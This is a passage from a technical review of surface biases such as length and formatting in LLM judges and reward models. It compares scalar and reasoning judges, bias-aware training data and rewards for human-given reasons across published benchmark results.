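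Selene and three of the scalar models in the table all started from versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which largely removes this difference. On length, Selene's 23.9% is in the middle of the scalar models' range of 15.5% to 38.2%. On formatting, it is about level with the worst of them. It is clearly worse than all three only on assertiveness. The explaining judges' deficit is therefore much smaller and less general than the results for Auto-J and Prometheus suggest.

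The judges' training data still differ. Park, Jwa and colleagues blame the poor results of earlier judges on datasets in which GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers. GPT-4 tends to write long answers, so a judge trained on such data learns to prefer them. The researchers' own generative judge supports this explanation. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 268,000 preference examples from other sources raised its accuracy on the length tests from 23.5% to 76.5%. That is far higher than any of the four scalar models scored, so generating a verdict as text does not in itself make a judge favour length.

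Scalar reward models also differ widely from one another. In the *BIASREDUCER* experiments, Liu and colleagues ran five of them on JudgeBiasBench's seven surface features. Accuracy on the rewritten pairs ranged from 57.8% to 73.9%. The smallest model, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Skywork's second series, scored highest, while two 7-billion-parameter models scored 57.8% and 63.2%. Differences in training can evidently change a scalar model's bias as much as one might hope explanations would.

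Zhou and colleagues view reasoning more favourably. They observe that prompted models with strong reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were less biased than other generative judges. This holds for the overall averages, but those models are also larger and better trained in other ways. On length, o4-mini lost 30.5% of its correct verdicts, more than Selene, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 22.5%, about the same as Selene. Both reasoning models did worse than the best scalar models.

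### Bias-aware data

For a controlled comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained their own judges, partly on bias-aware data, which are training pairs designed so that the worse answer has the attractive surface feature. Ye and colleagues padded correct answers to mislead a judge, whereas bias-aware data contain padded wrong answers, so that relying on the feature makes the judge less accurate.

Zhou and colleagues started with 65,000 preference examples that an earlier study, *GRAM* (2025), had used to fine-tune reward models. They kept the request and the better answer unchanged and had GPT-4o write an additional wrong answer that seemed plausible but contained a subtle error and strongly showed the chosen feature. One request was to say what 2 plus 2 is, "but spooky". The better answer gives 4 in a spooky voice, while the added answer gives the result as "undoubtedly" 666, a number with supernatural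 associations.

GPT-4o then checked that the better answer was still better. For example, it rejected a new answer to the request "I want to argue with you". The original answer offered a debate and asked for a topic, while the new one was a neatly formatted guide to arguing well, which GPT-4o judged more useful. A second model from another family made the same decision as GPT-4o on 83.7% of the examples, so about one decision in six depends on which model checks.

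The students who examined the test data also checked 100 of these training examples. They found the intended feature in 87 of them, but in only 12 of the 15 length examples. So some training answers meant to be overlong were not really overlong, which would make the data less effective against length bias than their label implies.

*OffsetBias* had tried a similar remedy in 2024, also pairing good answers with attractive but wrong ones. Park, Jwa and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 for particular kinds of error and let the attractive style emerge on its own, because GPT-4 struggled to write wrong answers with a specified bias at the right level of difficulty. One technique was to have a strong model answer a slightly different question, which produced a well-written answer that missed the point of the original question.

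### The same base model trained both ways

Zhou and colleagues trained a generative judge and a scalar reward model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with and without bias-aware data.

The generative judge learned in two stages. It first imitated reasoning that GPT-4o had written for 100 examples of each bias, about 1,200 in all. It then trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the judge writes several judgments of the same pair and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. A judgment scored 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, with half a point off for a broken format. The explanation did not affect the score, so a judgment with the right verdict lost no points for poor reasoning.

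The scalar model's loss on ordinary data requires the better answer to outscore the worse one by a set margin. With bias-aware data, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a contrastive loss:

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(y^+)/\tau} + e^{s(y^-)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(\tilde y_i)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the original better and worse answers, each $\tilde y_i$ is an added wrong answer with a surface feature, and $\tau$ controls how strongly score differences affect the loss. Suppose $\tau$ is 1, the original answers score 2 and 1, and a single padded wrong answer scores 1.5. The loss is 0.68, but it drops to 0.41 if the padded answer's score falls to 0. Minimizing the loss therefore discourages the model from rewarding padding.

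The table gives each judge's accuracy before and after the rewriting, and its BSR. The last column shows the share of all pairs that the judge gets right both times, which is its original accuracy multiplied by the share of its correct verdicts that stay the same after the rewriting.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | BSR | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
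| Generative, no training as a judge | 71.7% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 52% |
| Generative, ordinary data | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 58% |
| Scalar, ordinary data | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 51% |
| Generative, bias-aware data | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 64% |
| Scalar, bias-aware data | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 66% |

On ordinary data, the judge trained on explanations is less biased, with a BSR of 20.7% against 33.3%. This reverses the ranking of Auto-J and Skywork and is the study's best evidence in favor of judges that explain. It is also evidence against the suggestion that a scalar model's loss protects it from bias.

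However, the explanations may not be the cause. The generative judge also reasons before each verdict, and its output format may help by itself. *GRAM* trained a generative and a scalar reward model on the same preference data. The scalar model did better on test data that resembled the training data, and the generative model did better on data that didn't. JudgeBiasBench rewrites answers from a different dataset than the training examples, so one would expect a generative model to do well on it.

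Bias-aware data almost eliminate the difference between the scalar model and the judge, lowering the scalar model's BSR by 21 points and the judge's by 10. The change of loss probably accounts for little of the scalar model's drop, because in a later version of the study a scalar model trained without any bias-aware answers, apparently with the contrastive loss, still had a BSR of 30.4%. On this benchmark, a scalar model trained on bias-aware data without explanations (12.2%) is much less biased than a generative judge trained on ordinary data with explanations (20.7%).

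The result depends partly on model size. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the bias-aware training on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the generative judges' BSR fell noticeably as size increased, while the scalar models' BSR was low at every size. A small explaining judge may therefore be a poor choice even if a large one does well.

### Signs of an opposite bias

After bias-aware training, both models are more accurate on the biased pairs than on the original ones. A judge that ignored length and formatting would be no more accurate when the worse answer was made longer or given formatting. The scalar model is 5 points more accurate on the biased pairs, which suggests that it has begun to treat the added feature as a sign of a bad answer.

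The flips from wrong to right show this more clearly. After the rewriting, the scalar model trained on ordinary data correctly judged about 24% of the pairs it had first got wrong. The figure was about 58% with bias-aware training, and about 47% for the generative judge, compared with 32% before its training. Some of these flips may not be due to bias, since the filter kept only rewritten pairs on which Gemini identified the better answer, and those may be clearer than the originals. But every judge had the same filter, so it can't explain why bias-aware training made such flips so much more common.

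The training data would encourage an opposite bias, because every added answer has both the feature and an error. Park, Jwa and colleagues warn about this in their own data and advise mixing such examples with ordinary preferences. In JudgeBiasBench, the worse answer always has the feature, so a penalty on the features may explain part of the improvement from 33.3% to 12.2%, and part of the generative judge's improvement.

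Zhou and colleagues also ran general benchmarks, on which an opposite bias should lower accuracy somewhat. On RM-Bench, which varies style in both directions, the scalar model improved slightly, from 69.8% to 71.3%, so any opposite bias it had did not lower its overall accuracy. The generative judge fell from 61.8% to 59.3%. (The two kinds of model can't be compared on these benchmarks, because a generative judge had to be right with the answers in both orders.) Adding more bias-aware pairs lowered the generative judge's accuracy further. With as many bias-aware pairs as ordinary ones, it scored 53.2% on another benchmark, RMB, compared with 61.6% without any.

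### Twelve biases for one kind of judge, nine for the other

The generative judge's BSR is an average over all twelve biases, while the scalar model's covers only nine. Zhou and colleagues report results for each bias only for released models, so their results don't show how the judges they trained did on length, formatting or assertiveness. A rough calculation can still show how much the difference in coverage might matter.

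The nine shared biases make up 3,004 of the benchmark's 4,504 pairs, or two-thirds. If correct verdicts are spread evenly over the pairs, the BSR of the generative judge trained on ordinary data would be highest on the shared nine if none of its verdicts flipped on the other three. It would then be 20.7% × 1.5, or about 31%, still slightly below the scalar model's 33.3%. This extreme case is unlikely, because before training the judge's BSR averaged 31.6% on the three extra biases and 25.5% on the shared nine. Leaving out the extra three would therefore probably widen the gap in the judge's favour.

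After bias-aware training, either judge could be less biased on the shared biases. The scalar model's BSR on them is 12.2%, while the generative judge's average of 10.8% also covers three other biases. If the generative judge's BSR on those three were 8.0%, its BSR on the shared biases would also be 12.2%. A figure below 8.0% would mean the scalar model is less biased on the shared biases, and a figure above it would mean the generative judge is. Both are plausible, since the generative judge's training included examples of the three extra biases.

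Two judges with the same average could also differ on the features that matter here. One might be biased by statements about gender but not by length, and the other the reverse. A single model's results can vary widely across features. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the released scalar models, has a BSR of 3.5% for cited authorities and 22.2% for formatting.

### What the written reasons add

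The most relevant experiment varied only the first stage of the generative judge's training. Some versions imitated rationales from one of three teacher models, one imitated only the correct labels, and one skipped this stage. All of these then had the same reinforcement learning on bias-aware data, while two other versions, included for comparison, had none.

The intervals in the table are estimates of the error that comes from testing on a limited number of pairs. A judge that is right on about 72% of 4,504 pairs has about 3,250 correct verdicts. For a BSR of $p$ and $n$ correct verdicts, the standard error is

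$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.0054 for $p$ = 0.108 and $n$ = 3,250, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.1 percentage points, on each side.

| First stage | Reinforcement learning | BSR | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 26.9% | 25.4–28.4% |
| Rationales | No | 26.4% | 24.9–27.9% |
| None | Yes | 12.7% | 11.6–13.8% |
| Labels only | Yes | 14.3% | 13.1–15.5% |
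| Rationales from GPT-4o | Yes | 10.8% | 9.7–11.9% |
| Rationales from a second teacher | Yes | 12.1% | 11.0–13.2% |
| Rationales from a third teacher | Yes | 14.1% | 12.9–15.3% |

Imitating rationales alone lowered the BSR by half a point, well within the margin of error of about two points. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that Con-J's accuracy hardly improved when it only imitated good judgments. By contrast, reinforcement learning without rationales to imitate reduced the BSR from 26.9% to 12.7%, which is most of the total improvement.

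Rationales may still make the later stage more effective. A judge that started from GPT-4o's rationales ended 3.5 points below one that started from labels, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The second teacher's gap of 2.2 points barely exceeded its margin of error, and the third teacher's rationales were no better than labels.

The apparent benefit of rationales depends a good deal on the comparison. The label-only start ended 1.6 points worse than no first stage, a difference at the edge of the noise. If the difference is real, imitating bare verdicts may have harmed the judge, perhaps by making it less likely to reason in the second stage, and the gap between rationales and labels partly reflects that harm. Compared with no first stage, GPT-4o's rationales improved the result by 1.9 points and the second teacher's by 0.6, while the third teacher's made it 1.4 points worse. Only the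 1.9-point improvement exceeds the margin of error, and only slightly. The three rationale-trained judges average 12.3%, almost the same as the 12.7% for no first stage.

The difference in results between the teachers could mean that the quality or content of the rationales matters. Zhou and colleagues intended the reasoning to be "bias-aware", so GPT-4o's rationales may explicitly teach the judge to discount surface features. Any benefit would then come partly from instructions about bias, and ordinary explanations of why an answer is better might not provide it.

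The experiment also leaves little room for explanations to help, because all its reinforcement learning used bias-aware data, which already penalise a judge for relying on surface features. Explanations might help more when the preference data are ordinary, with uncorrected bias. The judge trained on ordinary data also had a first stage with rationales, but it was not compared with one that started from labels or skipped that stage. The judge's improvement over the untrained model, from 26.9% to 20.7%, could come entirely from the reinforcement learning.

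The intervals don't account for variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Zhou and colleagues' experiments on the amount of bias-aware data give a rough idea of its size. The BSR was 10.8% with one bias-aware pair for every four ordinary ones, 15.1% with two, 11.1% with three, and 11.9% with four. More bias-aware data is unlikely to raise the bias by 4 points and then lower it again, so much of this variation is probably chance. The four results have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If all of it came from random differences between runs, two runs of the same method would typically differ by 2 to 3 points, and the 3.5-point advantage of GPT-4o's rationales over labels would not be unusual. The 14-point effect of reinforcement learning on bias-aware data and the 12.6-point gap between the generative and scalar models on ordinary data would still stand out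 clearly.

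## Reasoning before the verdict without training on explanations

Judges trained on rationales usually write one before each verdict, which may reduce bias by itself. If reasoning first reduces bias just as much in judges without rationale training, the reduction comes from the reasoning, and developers may not need to collect explanations.

### The same judge with thinking on and off

The simplest way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to run one model with and without it, keeping the weights the same. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These models have a "thinking" setting that makes them write out their reasoning before they answer. The prompts were the same in both modes, and the judge received each pair in both orders.

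The pairs came from RewardBench, whose Chat Hard category includes answers that read well but are wrong or solve a slightly different task. Thinking raised the largest model's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% on Chat Hard and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning problems, but only from 95.1% to 96.1% on ordinary chat. The smallest model stayed below 50% on Chat Hard with or without thinking, although thinking raised its accuracy in easier categories.

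The bias tests used only the 4-billion-parameter model and a sample of 1,000 RewardBench pairs. To test length bias, Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the worse answer with on-topic but redundant sentences. They did this only for pairs with a verifiable answer, which came from Chat Hard and the reasoning problems. Most of the other tests added a sentence about one of the answers. They call the reported measure "consistency."

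| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Padded worse answer, Chat Hard | 59.45 | 71.89 |
| Padded worse answer, reasoning problems | 88.28 | 95.06 |
| Padded worse answer, average of the two | 73.86 | 83.48 |
| Answers in the opposite order | 83.36 | 91.27 |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.55 | 91.77 |
| Claim about who wrote an answer, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.20 | 93.24 |
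| Claim about the writer's social group | 87.80 | 93.19 |
| Irrelevant sentence about volunteering | 89.19 | 93.76 |

Thinking multiplied the 4-billion-parameter model's computation by an estimated 1.5 to 2.5, depending on the category. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead took about eight times as much computation as the plain prompt and raised accuracy by less than half as much as thinking did. The increase from thinking was small partly because reading the prompt takes most of the computation. On reasoning problems, the computation spent on writing rose about sevenfold, so the delay probably grew by a larger factor than total computation did.

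By the same estimates, writing still took 16% to 23% of the 4-billion-parameter model's computation with thinking off. That is far more than a one-letter verdict would need, so the judge apparently wrote a short explanation in that mode too. If so, the experiment compares brief reasoning with long reasoning, and it may understate the gain over a judge that writes only its verdict.

### What the consistency figures count

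Jayarao and colleagues define consistency as whether the verdict stays the same when the answers swap places. That definition doesn't cover padding, and elsewhere they describe the same figures as accuracy.

The 83.48 and 73.86 could be the percentages of verdicts that stayed the same after padding, which would mean that about 17% changed with thinking on and 26% with it off. But a judge that keeps a wrong verdict also counts as consistent. Both modes pick words partly at random, so some verdicts would change on a second run even without padding, and thinking may simply make verdicts more stable from run to run.

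If the figures are accuracy on padded pairs, they are less favourable to thinking. The thinking judge's lead shrinks from 18.7 points on ordinary Chat Hard pairs to 12.4 on padded ones, and from 19.0 to 6.8 on reasoning problems. The thinking judge would then be more accurate with or without padding, but no less sensitive to length. This comparison is rough because the padded pairs are a subset and may be easier or harder than the rest.

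Under either reading, the test is one-sided, because only the worse answers had padding. The published figures also aren't enough to calculate a bias sensitivity rate.

### Reward models that learn to reason from verdicts alone

Thinking mode is a general skill that Qwen3 learned before anyone used it as a judge. In 2025, several groups trained reward models specifically to reason about pairs of answers, with a training reward that depends on the verdict and takes no account of whether the reasons are good. They used GRPO, as Zhou and colleagues did for their generative judge. If judgment $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its weight in training depends on the rewards of all the judgments of the same pair:

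$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a judge writes seven judgments, five with the right verdict (reward 1) and two with the wrong one (reward −1). The mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each right judgment gets a weight of 0.63 and each wrong one gets −1.58. Every word of a right judgment gets the same positive weight, even words that praise an answer's length.

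*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses this method on about 420,000 preference pairs, with no written reasoning to imitate, but its prompt tells the judge to ignore the length and order of the answers.

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) split the judgment into two turns, a method they call branch-and-rethink. In the first turn, the judge picks one to three criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers in light of those problems and gives a verdict. The prompt for the second turn ranks correctness above presentation for factual and technical questions, so some of the judge's resistance to style bias may come from the instructions.

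In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of judge, one of them without explanations of verdicts. That kind started from Qwen models that had already learned general reasoning from 800,000 examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, and went straight to reinforcement learning. The other kind started from Qwen2.5-Instruct and imitated almost 9,000 rationales from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning. About a quarter of Claude's rationales reached the wrong verdict, so o3 rewrote those with the correct answer in view, which makes the rewritten rationales post-hoc.

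### Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons

In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The table compares the reasoning models with scalar models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which were trained only on labels and came out the same year.

| Model | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, imitated rationales first | 7 billion | 79.2% | 71.7% | 59.7% |
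| RM-R1, no rationales to imitate | 7 billion | 75.9% | 73.1% | 68.1% |
| RM-R1, imitated rationales first | 32 billion | 86.3% | 80.5% | 70.4% |
| RM-R1, no rationales to imitate | 32 billion | 89.5% | 85.4% | 76.7% |
| Reward Reasoning Model | 32 billion | 90.7% | 85.3% | 76.3% |
| Branch-and-rethink, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% |
| Branch-and-rethink, Qwen3 | 14 billion | 92.0% | 88.1% | 77.6% |
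| Scalar, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Scalar, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Scalar, Llama 3.1, larger dataset | 8 billion | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The two most closely matched models are both built on Qwen3 and have 8 billion parameters. They are almost equally accurate on easy comparisons, but the reasoning model is 6 points more accurate on hard ones, so its accuracy depends less on style. The scalar model was trained on 26 million pairs, and the reasoning model on a small fraction of that number.

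The scalar models built on Llama 3.1 still beat every reasoning model in the table, including those four times their size. A reward model can evidently do well on the hard comparisons without reasoning before its verdict.

The two groups' scores come from different evaluations, so differences of a few points between them may not be reliable. Four older scalar models score 6 to 12 points higher on hard comparisons in *Skywork-Reward-V2* than in the results of Chen and colleagues. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter model, gets 54.0% in the first and 44.8% in the second. If the newer scalar models' scores are similarly high, reasoning has a larger advantage on Qwen3 than the table shows, and the first Llama model's lead mostly disappears. The second Llama model's 16-point lead would probably remain.

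Reasoning also takes far longer. Jiao and colleagues measured 9.5 seconds per pair for their 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.015 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter scalar model.

### Most of the gain is in mathematics and code

The improvement is uneven across domains. Compared with the Skywork scalar model of the same size from 2024, the 8-billion-parameter branch-and-rethink model is more accurate by 33.5 points in mathematics and 22.5 in code, but by only 6.9 in chat, and it is 3 points worse in safety. (These figures average the easy, normal and hard comparisons.) A judge that can solve a problem itself can pick the right answer with little reliance on style. Open-ended requests may have nothing to solve, and length and formatting bias cause the most trouble there.

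The two kinds of RM-R1 differ in the same way. At 32 billion parameters, the version that never imitated rationales is 11.6 points better in mathematics and 7.3 in code, but 1.1 points worse in chat. Its higher hard accuracy therefore probably reflects its base model's training in general reasoning. This is evidence that skill at reasoning can matter more than having seen explanations of preferences, but it isn't conclusive because the two versions have different base models.

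*Reward Reasoning Model* includes a better control, DirectJudge, which uses the same base models and training data but gives its verdict without reasoning. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge, 7 billion | 86.0% | 69.7% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| With reasoning, 7 billion | 87.7% | 70.4% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 82.2% |
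| DirectJudge, 32 billion | 96.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| With reasoning, 32 billion | 94.7% | 81.1% | 90.7% | 98.3% | 91.2% |

Reasoning helped a great deal on reasoning problems and hardly at all elsewhere. On Chat Hard, the larger model was 4 points worse with reasoning (about 18 pairs), which may be partly chance. Thinking had raised the untrained Qwen3 judge's accuracy on the same category by almost 19 points. Reasoning probably didn't help DirectJudge there because it had already learned from preference pairs what the untrained judge had to work out each time.

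When Jiao and colleagues stopped penalising badly formatted output, their model began to skip the reasoning and write little more than its answer. Yet the 8-billion-parameter version's average on RM-Bench fell only from 85.0% to 84.2%. It isn't clear how often the model skipped the reasoning. If it did so on most pairs, writing the reasoning out contributed little to its accuracy.

The training data may explain some of the reasoning models' resistance to style. RM-R1's data include about 8,500 *OffsetBias* pairs, in which the worse answer is misleadingly attractive. But those pairs can't be the whole explanation. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter scalar model trained on the public dataset containing them scored only 42.4% on the hard comparisons. Chen and colleagues had removed part of that dataset because a stray formatting marker appeared only in its rejected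 answers, and the scalar model could have learned to rely on that marker.

### When reasoning leaves a bias in place

Some experiments find that reasoning doesn't reduce bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from four families on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number. The reasoning models had limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of thought, with ten samples in each condition. The reasoning model was not less biased in any family, and no model's bias reliably declined as it reasoned for longer. This is evidence against the general idea that more deliberation removes bias, but it may not carry over to length bias because the models were answering questions, not judging answers.

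Reasoning can also make a judge easier to mislead. In *SLMJury* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter judge checked solutions to mathematics problems. On one test set, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when its token limit was raised from 10 to 8,192. The new errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer, where the judge followed the plausible steps to the wrong conclusion. A long wrong answer offers more such steps than a short one, so longer reasoning could easily produce a length bias. Longer reasoning helped on other tasks. For example, a 4-billion-parameter judge improved from 71.4% to 94.6% at working out what a pronoun refers to.

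*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds a similar split in its case studies. Reasoning helped when a judge had to verify something, made little difference when the better answer was obvious, and sometimes did harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Jiao and colleagues found that their 14-billion-parameter model did best with two turns and got worse with three or four. They suspect that it began to find errors that weren't there.

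The average improvement in the thinking-on experiment doesn't hold for every bias and category. In one case, on Chat Hard with a claim about who wrote an answer, consistency was lower with thinking on (83.7) than with it off (85.7), though a difference that small could be chance.

A judge can also use its reasoning to justify a superficial preference. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the prompt asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and the other explains seven. A judge trained only on verdicts chose the first, calling it comprehensive and well organised, without checking whether the symptoms were right. The version also trained to imitate rationales gave accuracy the most weight and chose the second, because it classified some symptoms in the first answer as untypical.

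This example is only weak evidence for training on rationales. The second answer has longer explanations, so a judge that simply favoured explanatory text might choose it too. The trained judge's reasons are also questionable, since it listed vision loss among the untypical symptoms, and sickle-cell disease can cause vision loss by damaging the retina.

### Four combinations of training and reasoning

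Separating the effect of training on explanations from the effect of reasoning before the verdict requires four judges built on the same model. One is trained without explanations and gives its verdict immediately. The others add training on explanations, reasoning before the verdict, or both. If reasoning alone reduces bias as much as the combination does, training on explanations doesn't reduce bias further in a judge that reasons. If training on explanations reduces bias even when the judge gives its verdict immediately, the explanations have changed what the judge learned.

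Chen and colleagues come closest to filling all four cells, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They tested the reasoning-only version on RewardBench.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Rationales in training only | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| Reasoning at judging time only | 90.8% | – | – |
| Both | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

All four versions score within 0.6 points of each other on RewardBench, which is too close to rank them. Changes to the reasoning-only version's prompt, such as asking it to write its own criteria first, had raised its accuracy by 1.3 points, more than the 0.6 points that imitating rationales added.

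The other two benchmarks show larger differences. Without reasoning at judging time, rationale training raised the score by 1.3 points on RM-Bench and lowered it by half a point on RMB. The version with both rationale training and reasoning gained a further 2.4 points on RM-Bench and 7.6 on RMB. Most of the improvement therefore came with the switch to reasoning, but the two versions that reason also used reinforcement learning, while the other two learned by imitating correct verdicts. Imitating bare verdicts after training on rationales may also have erased some of what the model learned from them.

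These figures measure accuracy, and no study in this comparison measures length or style bias in all four combinations of rationale training and reasoning before the verdict. Jayarao and colleagues cover the two without rationale training, if their non-thinking judge counts as not reasoning. Zhou and colleagues cover the two with reasoning, where judges trained to imitate rationales were on average hardly less biased than the one trained by reinforcement learning without that step. Wang and colleagues also compare two judges that reason, one of which is rewarded for its reasons as well as its verdicts, but they mainly measure accuracy.

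The Con-J experiment compares a judge that has both rationale training and reasoning with one that has neither. The line between rationale training and outcome training isn't perfectly sharp, because Con-J's training sorts the model's own rationales by verdict, much as outcome training does. The clearest difference is that Con-J's training also uses hinted judgments.

ReCouPLe, a robot reward model, and the text classifiers that gave their label before the explanation show that training on reasons can sometimes help without reasoning at test time. But none of these models judge chat answers. The evidence doesn't include a two-sided padding test of a text reward model that trains on rationales and gives its verdict immediately, so Con-J's smaller length gap could be due entirely to the rationale it writes before each verdict.

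## Rewarding a judge for giving the reasons humans gave

A judge trained only on verdicts can learn to reach the right one for any reason, including an answer's length or layout. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues, a group from Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities, tested whether it helps to reward good reasons as well. They trained pairs of judges from the same base model on the same data. Both judges in a pair list reasons before the verdict, but one is rewarded for the verdict alone, while the other must also give reasons that human annotators gave. Any difference between the two should come from the reward for reasons.

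### Splitting human comments into single reasons

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their choices. Free-form comments are hard to match, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split them into atomic reasons, single points that someone could check against the answers. They told GPT-5 to keep specific faults, merge duplicates, ignore points on which annotators contradicted each other and discard vague or subjective remarks.

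In one example, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Response 1 suggests that the minister Geoffrey Howe may have called himself "mesmerized", then explains the difference between metaphor and fact. Response 2 says that no source supports the story. GPT-5 reduced three annotators' comments to three faults in Response 1: it gives no evidence for the "mesmerized" remark, it never directly denies the user's claim, and its discussion of metaphor is irrelevant. GPT-5 discarded the comment that Response 2 was better because it was "less subjective".

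For testing, Wang and colleagues prepared 1,000 pairs from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, with three to seven reasons each. They also collected lists of reasons from a different group of annotators for 207 pairs of creative-writing answers.

### Rationale consistency

Rationale consistency measures how many of the human reasons a judge finds. In the tests, the judge lists five reasons, and another language model scores how fully each one expresses a given human reason. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score between human reason $i$ and the judge's reason $j$, from 0 (missing or too vague) to 1 (fully matched). For $N$ pairs of answers, with $H_n$ as the set of human reasons for pair $n$,

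$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_n|}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Here $\pi$ matches the two lists, using each reason at most once, so one broad reason can't count as a match for several human ones.

In the example of advertisements for the game Tips, o3-mini scored 0 out of 4 and o3 scored 3 out of 4. The annotators had noted that A omits the name, is too long, and uses hashtags, which they thought unsuitable for advertisements, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

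The only human reason o3 missed was the complaint about hashtags, which is a matter of style. To get a full score, the judge would have had to criticise A's formatting. The complaint about length also depends on the hashtags, because three of A's four advertisements are 105 to 120 characters long with them, and all four are under 100 without them.

The measure seems stable. When Wang and colleagues replaced the model that does the matching, the scores hardly changed ($R^2$ = 0.983). Judges also ranked similarly on the general and creative-writing pairs (rank correlation 0.85). The best of 19 leading models scored only about 0.4. But the measure shows how well a judge agrees with annotators, not whether it is biased, because annotators can have surface preferences too.

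### The reward for reasons and verdict together

For training, Wang and colleagues score the list of reasons by average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit to matches near the top. They then multiply it by the reward for the verdict:

$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k, \qquad R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match, and $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A judge that matches three of four human reasons scores 0.75 for its reasons if the matches come first in its list, but only 0.44, which is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5)/4, if they come second, third and fifth.

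The product rule changes what the judge learns from a right verdict. Training uses GRPO, so each judgment's weight depends on how its reward compares with those of the other judgments for the same pair. Suppose the judge writes eight judgments, five of them with the right verdict. A reward for the verdict alone gives each of the five a weight of 0.77. Now suppose that only two of the five cite human reasons, with rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. Under the product rule, these two get weights of 2.5 and 0.5. The other three right verdicts get −0.5, the same as the wrong ones, so training discourages both equally.

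If none of the eight judgments matches a human reason, all eight rewards are 0 and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Such pairs may include many that annotators decided on a general impression, which style could have strongly influenced. The product rule would then partly filter the training data, and this filtering alone could reduce bias.

Average precision does little to discourage long lists, because reasons listed after the last match don't lower the score. Wang and colleagues limit the list to five reasons in testing but not in training. In the example with four human reasons, a fourth match in tenth place would still add 0.1 to the reward. The natural-language-feedback study by the other Wang and colleagues (RM-NLHF) shows the risk. When they rewarded a judge for the share of human points it found, it piled up critiques and its benchmark accuracy fell. They switched to a measure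 that also penalises surplus points, but late in long training runs the judge began to repeat the same critique, so they had the matching model check for repetition.

### Accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench

The table compares the judges on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues trained judges of two sizes, starting from Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

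| Judge and reward | RM-Bench chat | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code | RM-Bench safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict only | 72.3% | 92.6% | 77.8% | 91.7% | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14B, verdict and reasons | 75.7% | 95.7% | 82.2% | 93.2% | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30B, verdict only | 68.7% | 95.9% | 81.3% | 93.6% | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| 30B, verdict and reasons | 74.9% | 95.5% | 84.4% | 93.6% | 87.1% | 82.0% |

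Rewarding the judges for giving human reasons raised their average accuracy across the two sizes by almost 3 points on RM-Bench and by 7 to 8 on JudgeBench. The larger judge gained 2.2 and 6.3 points. JudgeBench mostly requires a judge to work out which answer is correct, so the bigger gain there suggests that the human reasons taught the judges to check answers more carefully. That may make them rely less on style, but the JudgeBench gain doesn't measure this.

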